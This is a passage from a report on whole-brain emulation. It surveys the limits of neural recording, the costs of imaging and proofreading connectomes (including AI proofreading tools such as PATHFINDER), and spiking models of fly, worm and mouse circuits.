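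The data rate also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts. In every species, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life. A 2024 analysis by Mineault and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues quote, found about 3.3 million "neuron-hours" of single-neuron recordings from animals in public archives. That is equivalent to recording all 70 million neurons of one mouse brain for less than three minutes. The archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data of all kinds, a tenth of the million hours that Mineault spoke of at the Berkeley workshop. The largest share comes from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients, which mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that laboratories have published less than 5% of what they have recorded.

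### Why recording alone cannot fix the parameters

Even a complete recording might not determine how a brain works. Suppose that a neuron's activity *c* depends on two others, with activities *a* and *b*:

*c* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

A modeller wants to find the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which are the strengths of the two connections. If the two input neurons always fire together, *a* equals *b* and the equation becomes *c* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*a*, so the recording reveals only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 4, the weights could be 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 5 and −1, where the negative weight means that the second neuron inhibits the third. All these models fit the recording perfectly, but they predict different values of *c* when the two inputs fire separately. Recording for longer helps only if the animal does something that makes the inputs fire separately.

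The problem is much worse in real circuits because they have thousands of inputs and many feedback loops. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that many sets of parameters fit the observed activity even when the recordings are extensive and the wiring is known.

Controlled stimulation, or perturbation, removes the ambiguity. If a researcher uses optogenetics to activate only the first neuron, *b* is zero and the response gives *w*₁ directly. Such experiments can also push a circuit into states it would never enter naturally, which gives the modeller more information per hour of recording.

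In 2023, Randi and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others, measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. That is about a quarter of all possible pairs if each direction counts separately. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses. This is strong evidence that a connectome without functional data can mislead a modeller. Another group proposed that year to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expect the experiments to take thousands of hours but have not published a budget.

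Testing every pair of neurons in a fruit fly would be infeasible, since 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion pairs. Pospisil and colleagues suggest using the connectome to choose which pairs to test. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, so about two million would need testing if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other. The worm results count against that assumption, at least for worms, which rely heavily on signals outside the synapse. If flies do too, this approach would miss some important pairs.

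The methods also have practical limits. The light used to stimulate neurons can interfere with the light used to record them, and calcium sensors are often too slow to show exactly how a neuron responded. In zebrafish, researchers still struggle to target single neurons reliably, and the larval stage is too short to test every neuron.

### Recording and mapping the same animal

Modellers would most like an aligned dataset, with recordings and a wiring map from the same individual. Otherwise they have to fit one animal's activity to another's wiring. The most ambitious example comes from Google, Harvard and Janelia. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and the collaboration set out to map the same brain down to its synapses. Schons says the project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million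 since 2019, though he expects later datasets to be much cheaper.

The team held the fish's head still and showed it moving patterns, flashes and changes in light. They detected its attempts to swim from its motor nerve signals and moved the scene to match, as if the fish were swimming through it. The recording lasts about two hours and captures the brain roughly once a second, giving about 7,200 snapshots.

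ZAPBench is also a public test of how well a model can predict the fish's brain activity from earlier activity. Models are trained on 70% of the data from eight types of task, then tested on the remaining data and on a ninth task left out of training. In one early attempt, a model that used the raw video predicted better than models that used each neuron's trace, but only when the input was a short stretch of past activity. Training it first on two other fish did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues think that such models need either much more data or some built-in knowledge of biology, which the connectome could supply.

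A draft of that connectome now exists. Google Research's *Open datasets* lists it as Fish Fire&Wire, the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, and dates the draft to 2026. The fish is almost certainly the one used in ZAPBench, because the same institutions and many of the same people produced both datasets, though neither Google nor Janelia says so outright.

The map still needs a lot of proofreading. Janelia expects the work to take about 35 person-years in total and is releasing interim versions. Laboratories can request access if they agree to wait until 1 December 2027 to submit papers or preprints that use the data. Outside groups therefore can't publish evidence before then on whether the wiring improves predictions of the fish's activity.

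A smaller aligned dataset, *Fish1.5*, covers part of the midbrain and hindbrain of a seven-day-old zebrafish. It also marks the main type of inhibitory neuron, so modellers do not have to guess from the images which cells suppress their neighbours.

The best-known mammalian dataset comes from MICrONS, a project that the US intelligence research agency IARPA set up in 2016. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, at 6 to 10 samples a second, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes. They then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. They have proofread a small fraction of the neurons so far.

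MICrONS provides much longer recordings than ZAPBench, but from only 0.2% of the brain. Many of the signals that drive the recorded neurons come from unrecorded parts of the brain, so a modeller has to guess them. In ZAPBench's zebrafish, most of these inputs come from neurons that were also recorded. The MICrONS recordings also leave out inhibitory neurons.

### Learning in small brains, inferring in large ones

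Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they think it will never be feasible in a human brain. Light penetrates little more than a millimetre into the tissue, and enough electrodes to cover the rest would destroy it. Mapping the brain's wiring has no equivalent limit, because researchers can slice dead tissue and image it for as long as they need.

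Because functional data are scarce, researchers plan to learn the rules that link brain structure to function in small animals and apply them to larger brains. According to Schons, modellers will have to make up for missing recordings in any brain larger than about a cubic millimetre. He calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

The forecast is less settled for mice than for people. The same report lists recording 100 million neurons, more than a mouse has, as a challenge for the next decade. It also suggests that ultrasound could one day record whole mouse brains at single-cell resolution, since sound travels much further through tissue than light does. Current ultrasound sensors are far from this. They resolve about 100 micrometres, several times the width of a neuron, and take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal.

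The proposal also depends on the rules carrying over between species. Worms are a doubtful guide because so many of their neurons don't spike, and flies are only distantly related to mammals. Zebrafish are the best candidate of the three because they are vertebrates with spiking neurons. Researchers could test early whether the rules carry over by applying those learned from zebrafish to the mouse neurons mapped by MICrONS and comparing the predictions with the neurons' recorded activity.

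## Mapping the wiring: imaging and the cost of proofreading

Preserved tissue can be stored until it is imaged, so the main obstacle to mapping the wiring of large brains has been the human labour of correcting errors in the map. In 2023, that labour looked likely to cost billions of dollars for a single mouse brain.

### From preserved tissue to a connectome

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers therefore want each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in an image to be 10 to 20 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so nearly every connectome so far has come from electron microscopes.

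Technicians first stain the fixed tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories then cut the tissue into slices and keep them on tape or a silicon wafer. They can image a slice again later, but each one is 30 to 100 nanometres thick, which limits detail in depth. Other laboratories image a solid block and use an ion beam to remove as little as 5 to 20 nanometres at a time. This gives finer detail in depth but destroys every layer.

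The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They capture up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million, after accounting for downtime and sample changes. Imaging a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at 10 nanometres per voxel would take one microscope about 80 years at 200 million voxels a second, or twenty microscopes about four years.

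Software then aligns the images. The best methods leave about 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring images misaligned. At 20 nanometres per image, a millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images, so it would cross about 30 misaligned pairs.

Next, neural networks group the voxels by cell, a step called segmentation. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and fills outwards until it reaches the membrane. The networks make two kinds of mistake. In a split error, they break one neuron into several pieces, so some of its synapses end up on fragments with no cell body. In a merge error, they join two neurons into one, which adds false connections. Proofreaders check the images and the three-dimensional shapes, then rejoin split neurons and separate merged ones.

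### Why mouse neurons take so long to correct

Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Based on the brain volumes in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), the mouse brain has 57 times as much tissue per neuron as the fly brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use a larger fly brain volume, which lowers the ratio to about 25.

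The longer an axon is, the harder it is to trace without error. Suppose software loses track of an axon once in every 50,000 images, and that its mistakes are independent. It would trace one millimetre of axon correctly about 37% of the time, and ten millimetres about once in 22,000 attempts. Many mouse axons run for several millimetres, so nearly all of them would need some correction.

The 40-hour figure is one expert's estimate for the MICrONS data. It covers only the nearby branches of the axon of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron and one of the hardest to trace. Simpler neurons take less time, but by the time of the 2025 report, proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in MICrONS, and about 100 of 16,000 in the largest comparable sample of human cortex.

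### What a mouse connectome looked like in 2023

*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British health research charity Wellcome, was a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. It estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and recommended a complete map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

Schons gives the report's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. Imaging would need 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and would produce about 500 petabytes of data. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), breaks down the same estimate and also includes $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation. Payne says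 that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but by his own figures the share is about 86% at the low end of the range and 95% at the high end.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a much lower proofreading cost, "upwards of $1 billion". Wages could explain much of the gap. Dividing $7–21 billion by 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person per year, roughly what a skilled employee costs in a rich country. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreaders cost $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year, which would bring the total down to $2 billion.

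Both versions assume that most neurons are far easier to proofread than pyramidal cells. Spread over 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years is about three hours per neuron. At 40 hours per neuron, the work would take more than a million person-years.

### Software that recognises a plausible neuron

Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, in May 2025. It starts with a segmentation that deliberately contains too many splits, then joins the small fragments that it predicts belong together.

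PATHFINDER generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments and uses a second model to evaluate the resulting shapes. This model, described in *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), receives a piece of the proposed neuron as a cloud of 8,192 points on the cell's surface, all within 10 micrometres of a central point. Its developers trained it on fragments of 1,795 proofread mouse axons and on false examples made by joining pieces of two different neurons. It learns to reject shapes that real neurons don't have, such as an axon with another cell's branch attached. A segmentation network can miss such errors because it processes only a small region at a time.

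Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on a high-quality set of electron microscope images. Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, without making clear whether this is an hour of computing or an hour of human work. A later Google result settles the question. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, state that a 4.4% reduction in errors would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, the whole job would take 157 ÷ 0.044, or about 3,570 person-years. The rate that Schons gives leads to almost the same number if the hours are human:

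- 500 billion cubic micrometres ÷ 67,200 = 7.4 million hours
- 7.4 million hours ÷ 2,080 working hours a year = about 3,580 person-years

The two results are too close to be a coincidence, so the rate is almost certainly per human hour. Proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $74 million at $10 an hour, or $250–750 million at the pay implied by Wellcome's estimate.

The 84-fold figure somewhat overstates the improvement because it implies a starting point of about 300,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's figure. Measured against Wellcome's 100,000, the improvement is 28-fold, which is still enough to reduce the cost of proofreading from many times that of imaging to roughly the same level.

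However, the projection extends a result from one small piece of mouse cortex to a whole brain. The images were unusually good, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that imaging defects such as missing slices are a leading cause of manual work. Other brain regions contain neurons of different shapes, and the model must be trained on proofread examples. The 4.4% improvement came from adding synthetic examples to its training data. Rieger and colleagues generated 126 million artificial fragments, which experts could not tell from real ones.

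Software has already reduced the work on a finished map. *Autoproof* (2025) describes models trained on proofreaders' decisions from the map of the male fruit fly's nervous system. The models recovered about 90% of the useful merges for about 20% of the effort, and the mapping team added some of the models' merges to the map automatically. Use in a real map is stronger evidence of practical value than a separate benchmark, though fly neurons are the easier case.

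Even with these tools, Januszewski and Jain say that verifying and labelling a fly brain takes years of human effort. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) still calls proofreading "the rate-limiting step". Its dataset of more than 716,000 expert decisions about split and merge errors in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue may help to change that. Developers can use it to train one model on several species and test it on both kinds of error.

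### Enlarging the tissue

In expansion microscopy, technicians soak a thin section of fixed tissue in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then soften the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells evenly, pulling the cell's molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating the process with a second and third gel can enlarge the sample more than 20-fold in each direction. Two points 20 nanometres apart then end up more than 400 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. At 20-fold expansion, a mouse brain would fill about four litres.

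Early versions could show selected proteins but not the dense tangle of membranes and fibres that software needs to trace every neuron. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated LICONN, a method that shows this dense structure. They stained nearly all the proteins in samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, expanded the tissue and photographed it with a standard light microscope. The images resolved details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. The kind of segmentation network used on electron microscope images could trace the neurons, with comparable accuracy after manual proofreading.

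The method also provides some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that mark gap junctions, the channels through which cells exchange electrical signals directly. They also trained a model to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of stains a larger project needs.

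LICONN's main weakness is speed. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so a single microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, against 80 years for the fastest electron microscope. This gap matters less because the LICONN team used relatively inexpensive equipment, whereas one advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up. Faster light microscopes exist, and some have already imaged whole expanded mouse brains, but at lower resolution. Payne expects them to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. Nobody seems to have combined that speed with LICONN's detail across a whole mammalian brain yet.

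### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before any software traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses genes that make each cell produce a random combination of protein tags. Researchers expand the tissue, then stain, photograph and wash it repeatedly to identify each cell's tags. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations. If two fragments carry the same combination, software can match them even when the tissue between them is missing or too blurred to trace.

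The idea goes back to Brainbow, a 2007 technique that coloured neurons with random mixtures of fluorescent proteins but produced only about 100 distinguishable colours. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that PRISM's barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as those of earlier multicolour methods. The pilot study covered part of a mouse's hippocampus.

A mouse has far more neurons than PRISM has barcodes, so about 270 neurons would share each one. This matters less than it sounds, because confusion arises mainly when neurons with the same barcode are in contact. If there are *n* neurons with *k* partners each, and 2ᵇ equally common barcodes, the number of neurons that share a barcode with a partner is approximately:

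*n* × *k* ÷ 2ᵇ

For a mouse with 4,000 partners per neuron and 18 tags, this comes to about 1.1 million neurons, or 1.5%. For a human brain with 25 tags, Zanichelli and colleagues find that about 10 million of the 80 billion neurons would be affected. They think this compares well with the error rates of electron microscopy, and software could use position and shape to resolve many of these cases. In practice the number of confusing pairs would be higher, since axons also run alongside many cells they never connect to, and some barcodes will be more common than others.

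Getting the barcodes into the cells is a harder problem. PRISM and similar methods use viruses to deliver the genes, and a leading virus for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The tags also have to spread evenly through each neuron, or the far end of an axon may seem to have a different barcode from its cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that barcoding cannot yet produce a whole-brain connectome.

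Payne, who is developing PRISM, is more optimistic. He predicted in December 2024 that it could make a mouse connectome possible within five years and cut its cost at least 100-fold. This would require barcode diversity and image volume to grow about tenfold every year. He also wrote that the tracing models still needed a lot of work before they could remove proofreading as the bottleneck.

### X-rays

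X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so researchers could cut a brain into fewer pieces and trace neurons across fewer boundaries. X-ray imaging also usually leaves the sample intact, so they can image it again with another method. At Foresight's workshops, advocates said X-ray microscopes could image a human brain in about a year.

That would require far better equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments that approached a resolution of 30 nanometres in samples of several cubic millimetres, and a 2023 study that resolved individual synapses under special conditions. The work generally depends on synchrotrons, large particle accelerators where demand for X-ray beam time already far exceeds supply. Simulations of whole-brain imaging are encouraging, but imaging a real brain would require much better detectors, and high doses of radiation damage the tissue.

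A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to scan a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. Its voxels would be 30 times as wide as the 10-nanometre voxels of a detailed connectome, so the scan needs 27,000 times fewer of them. It could reveal cells and larger fibres but would miss the thinnest axons, so its speed would be a poor guide to how quickly X-rays could map every synapse.

### The price of a neuron

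Cost per neuron is a way to compare projects of very different sizes. The figures below come from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the last column shows each one multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain.

| Map | Cost per neuron | Cost for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome (1986) | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Recent larval zebrafish projects | About $100 | $10 million |
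| Mouse, proofreading only, before PATHFINDER | About $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target for a billion-dollar project | About $10 | $0.7 billion |
| Human, target for a billion-dollar project | About $0.01 | $0.9 billion |

The $1,000 figure is the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for pyramidal neurons. They estimate that the labour costs $400 per neuron (40 hours at $10 an hour) and that a reconstruction service would charge $500 to $1,000. The table therefore overstates the cost of a whole mouse brain, which contains many simpler cells.

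PATHFINDER's projected 7.4 million hours would come to about six minutes per mouse neuron, which would cost roughly $1 at outsourced wages or $4 to $11 at Wellcome's. Imaging at Wellcome's price would add $3 to $4 per neuron. A mouse connectome could therefore plausibly cost about a billion dollars if PATHFINDER works as well on the rest of the brain as on the test sample, and if alignment and segmentation become much cheaper than the $800 million in Payne's breakdown. Payne expects newer segmentation methods to cost 10 to 100 times less.

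Schons goes further, suggesting that PATHFINDER, barcodes and expansion microscopy together could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions, once the microscopes are paid for. The higher estimate for the first connectome looks safer, since $100 million is less than half of what Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost.

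Wellcome's imaging estimate of $200–300 million may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so running twenty for five years would cost $0.9–4.4 billion. Wellcome's estimate works out at only a few hundred dollars an hour. To get close to that rate, a project would have to buy its own microscopes and keep them running almost constantly. Otherwise, imaging would replace proofreading as the largest expense.

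The US National Institutes of Health is funding the groundwork through BRAIN CONNECTS, which it launched in 2023. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. Proofreading that thirtieth would take about 120 person-years at PATHFINDER's rate. No map of that size seems to have been finished yet, and the 2025 report lists one cubic millimetre as the largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain. Januszewski and Rieger wrote in April 2026 that Google had recently begun mapping a small section of mouse brain and that entire mammalian brains remained "far out of reach".

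### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so every cost that depends on volume is 2,400 times higher. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading a human connectome would take 8.6 million person-years and cost about $180 billion even at $10 an hour. This is around $2 per neuron, 200 times the per-neuron target for a billion-dollar project. Mapping a human brain would therefore require software that works with almost no human correction.

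Even with fully automated proofreading, the project would be unaffordable because imaging is also far too slow. The 91-beam electron microscope that would take 80 years to image a mouse brain would take about 190,000 years to image a human one. Finishing in a year would require about 190,000 of these microscopes, which would cost between $95 billion and $1.9 trillion at the prices Zanichelli and colleagues give for an advanced instrument.

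Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, assuming that software does the proofreading. He multiplied his estimate for a mouse connectome by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neuron counts. Scaling by volume instead would raise the $100 billion figure to about $240 billion, even if the mouse connectome costs only $100 million.

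The data would also be hard to store. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. They estimate 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes for compressed data, before backups. One existing method compresses brain images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction, which would leave about 20 exabytes. Reaching a petabyte would mean discarding nearly all the images and keeping little more than the neurons' shapes and connections. That would be risky while nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs.

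Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants software to compress them as they arrive. At the same price per byte, storing the images of a human brain would cost more than $2 trillion uncompressed and about $19 billion with 128-fold compression.

Moving the data looks more manageable. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits a second in greyscale, or about 5 terabits after compression. Imaging in thirty colours, which a project might do to read barcodes and other protein labels, would raise the compressed rate to about 140 terabits. Google's data centres have already carried 13,000 terabits a second internally, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect bandwidth to be a fundamental obstacle if the computers are next to the microscopes.

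The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy feasible for a whole mouse brain but says the volume of data makes it impossible for a human one. Its Axonal Connectomics project instead aims to map most of the large, insulated axons in the human brain at lower resolution. Such a map would show how distant regions connect but would lack the synapses that a minimal brain emulation requires.

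## Turning a wiring map into a working model

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join each pair. To run it as a model, researchers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly its effect fades, and how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. Inferring these properties from anatomy is the structure-to-function problem, also called the translation problem at the workshops. It matters most in mice and humans, where recordings cannot supply the missing values.

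Images reveal some of what is missing. In 2021 Holler and colleagues combined electrical measurements in slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that larger synapses were stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a landmark and say that size predicts strength reliably. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues are more cautious about the same experiment in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026). They write that size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in some classes of synapse, and that synapses that look alike can behave differently. A synapse's effect at the cell body also depends on the branch its signal travels along, because branches differ in shape and in their ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane.

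### Equations for neurons and synapses

The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It works like a leaky bucket. Input raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, the voltage drains back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. One equation describes the voltage:

*τ* · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

- *u* is the voltage across the membrane, and d*u*/d*t* is the rate at which it changes.
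- *u*₀ is the resting voltage, to which the cell returns when it has no input.
- *τ* is the time constant, which sets how quickly the charge leaks away.
- *I*(*t*) is the current arriving from other neurons at time *t*.
- *R* is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much voltage a given current produces.

When *u* reaches the threshold *θ*, the neuron spikes and *u* drops to a reset value. If that value is the resting voltage and the input is steady, the time between spikes is:

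*T* = *τ* · ln[*RI* ÷ (*RI* − (*θ* − *u*₀))]

Suppose that *τ* is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. An input of 20 millivolts (*RI* = 20) makes the neuron fire about 36 times a second. Overestimating that input by half, as 30 millivolts, doubles the modelled rate to 72 times a second, while underestimating it by 30%, as 14 millivolts, means the model neuron never fires.

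This is a point-neuron model, and it also ignores ion channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations (1952) include the channels, tracking the flow of sodium and potassium separately, along with the gates that open and close as the voltage changes. The equations reproduce the shape of a real spike and how the cell responds to different inputs, but a modeller has to find many more parameters.

Compartment models add the neuron's shape by dividing the cell into segments, each with its own voltage, and letting current flow between neighbouring segments. They can show a branch producing a local spike or responding differently when two signals arrive together. Some have thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough in many situations.

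Zanichelli and colleagues give these costs for one neuron:

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery after a spike | 10–40, or up to thousands at high accuracy |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and the state of the ion channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Compartment model | Voltage, and often channels, in each segment | Grows with the number of segments |

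The Izhikevich model, a compromise between simplicity and realism, has only two changing quantities and four parameters but can imitate many firing patterns, including bursts. Far more detailed simulations track the individual atoms of an ion channel, but they usually cover less than a few microseconds, whereas a channel may take milliseconds to open.

Synapses also need equations, the simplest of which adds a fixed jump to the receiving neuron's current whenever a spike arrives. A more realistic one, the alpha function, makes the current rise and then fade. The Tsodyks-Markram model also gives each synapse a limited supply of resources that spikes use up, so a synapse can weaken during rapid firing and recover within seconds as the supply refills.

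### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, the Berkeley fly model described earlier, has very simple neurons and nearly complete wiring. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses, and takes its electrical constants from earlier studies of flies. The strength of each connection is:

*w* = *W* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses in the connectome between the two neurons. The sign *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took these signs from software predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. *W* is the strength of a single synapse and is the same throughout the brain.

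The team fitted only one parameter, *W*, choosing its value so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated other taste neurons in the model and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that trigger grooming.

The team tested the model by comparing its activity with calcium recordings, silencing neurons in the model and in real flies, and using light to activate neurons that the model predicted would trigger a behaviour. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Using the model, they also found that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. A companion study used the model to identify separate circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

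This is good evidence that wiring and signs alone determine much of how a circuit behaves, at least in the circuits tested. The model had only one adjustable number, so the team could not have tuned it to match 164 results one by one. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which calls the results encouraging, so that judgment is partly his own.

The tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already understood well. The model leaves out gap junctions because the connectome doesn't include them. It treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory signals, although in a real fly they also change how other neurons respond. Its neurons are silent unless something drives them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect, although it would in a living brain, where many neurons fire all the time. Zanichelli and colleagues list a fly model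 with realistic background activity among the projects nobody had completed by 2025.

### Training a model to see

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took another approach to the missing parameters, in a model of the fly's visual system. They had detailed wiring for only a small region, but the visual system consists of repeating columns of similar circuits, so they extended the pattern to 721 columns and about 45,000 neurons. They used data on gene activity to work out which connections excite and which inhibit.

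Next they assumed that the circuit's function is to detect motion. They converted frames from the animated film *Sintel* into the hexagonal pattern of a fly's eye and trained the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point. Training left the wiring fixed and adjusted the resting voltages, time constants and synapse strengths, with all cells of one type sharing the same values.

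The trained model reproduced properties of fly neurons that it had not been trained on. Some of its cells responded to light turning on and others to light turning off, and the T4 and T5 cell types preferred particular directions of motion, as they do in flies. Much of this resemblance disappeared when the team scrambled the signs or the wiring, so it depended on the connectome as well as on training.

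The model is not a minimal brain emulation, because its neurons don't spike and it covers about a third of the fly's brain cells. Kording and colleagues raise the more general objection that the parameters depend on the task the modeller assumes, and may need to change if the task does. Motion detection is a reasonable guess for this circuit, but naming a single task is much harder for a region involved in memory, or for a whole brain.

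Cowley and colleagues (2024) relied much less on anatomy and more on experiments. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies and genetically silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. When they trained their model on data from silenced flies, they switched off the matching artificial unit, so that each unit would come to represent its own cell type's contribution to behaviour. The units' activity then had a 35% correlation with recordings from real neurons, although the team had trained the model only on behaviour. The model is far from an emulation, but it shows how much perturbation data can add to a model even without a wiring diagram.

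### Detailed neurons in a worm

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, models neurons in much more detail than the fly models do but includes only 136 of the worm's 300. It divides each neuron into segments less than two micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The model controls a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the worm senses. The older OpenWorm project, from which Zhao's team took many components, sent signals from neurons to muscles but not back.

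The team compared five of the model's neurons with electrical recordings of real ones and assigned parameters to the others according to their function. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in real worms. The finished model crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, and disrupting its synapses or gap junctions impairs this movement.

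BAAIWorm matches the recordings only loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076 in the correlations between neurons, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the model was optimised to match these correlations. The optimisation could also make synapses excitatory or inhibitory regardless of what biologists know about them. BAAIWorm therefore shows that a detailed model can produce one real behaviour, but not that its synapses resemble the worm's.

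Like every other worm simulation the 2025 report reviewed, the model also leaves out neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins. It does not learn, even though real worms readily learn to associate smells with food.

### Successors and lookalikes

Eon Systems' 2026 demonstration of a fly brain model in a simulated body drew sharp criticism. Kording and colleagues cite a 2026 Verge article, "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which seems to be about Eon. They use it to argue that even interesting results attract legitimate scepticism when nobody has agreed in advance how to measure success. This concession is somewhat more credible because two of them, Shiu and Richie Kohman, have ties to the company.

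A simulated fly can move realistically without a brain model, so realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly with 67 body segments and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it. It walks, flies and makes sharp turns much as real flies do. The 2024 version of NeuroMechFly, another virtual body, is more informative because it used Lappalainen's model to process what the simulated fly saw as it followed another fly.

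Models of mammalian brains have been built without complete wiring maps. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses. It placed a possible connection wherever two neurons' branches came close, then removed connections until the density of synapses looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. Kording and colleagues also cite a 2025 simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but it is little evidence that the connections are right.

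A model that matches one kind of data may not match another. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a piece of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 point neurons around them. They adjusted the connections until the firing rates agreed with electrode recordings. A 2023 study found that the model had the wrong pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. Changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas fixed this, which showed that the original model had produced plausible spikes with connections that were at least partly wrong.

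### Which details matter

A model may give wrong results because its parameters are wrong or because it omits something essential. Several speakers in Oxfordshire thought most emulation plans omitted something essential, though they disagreed about what it was.

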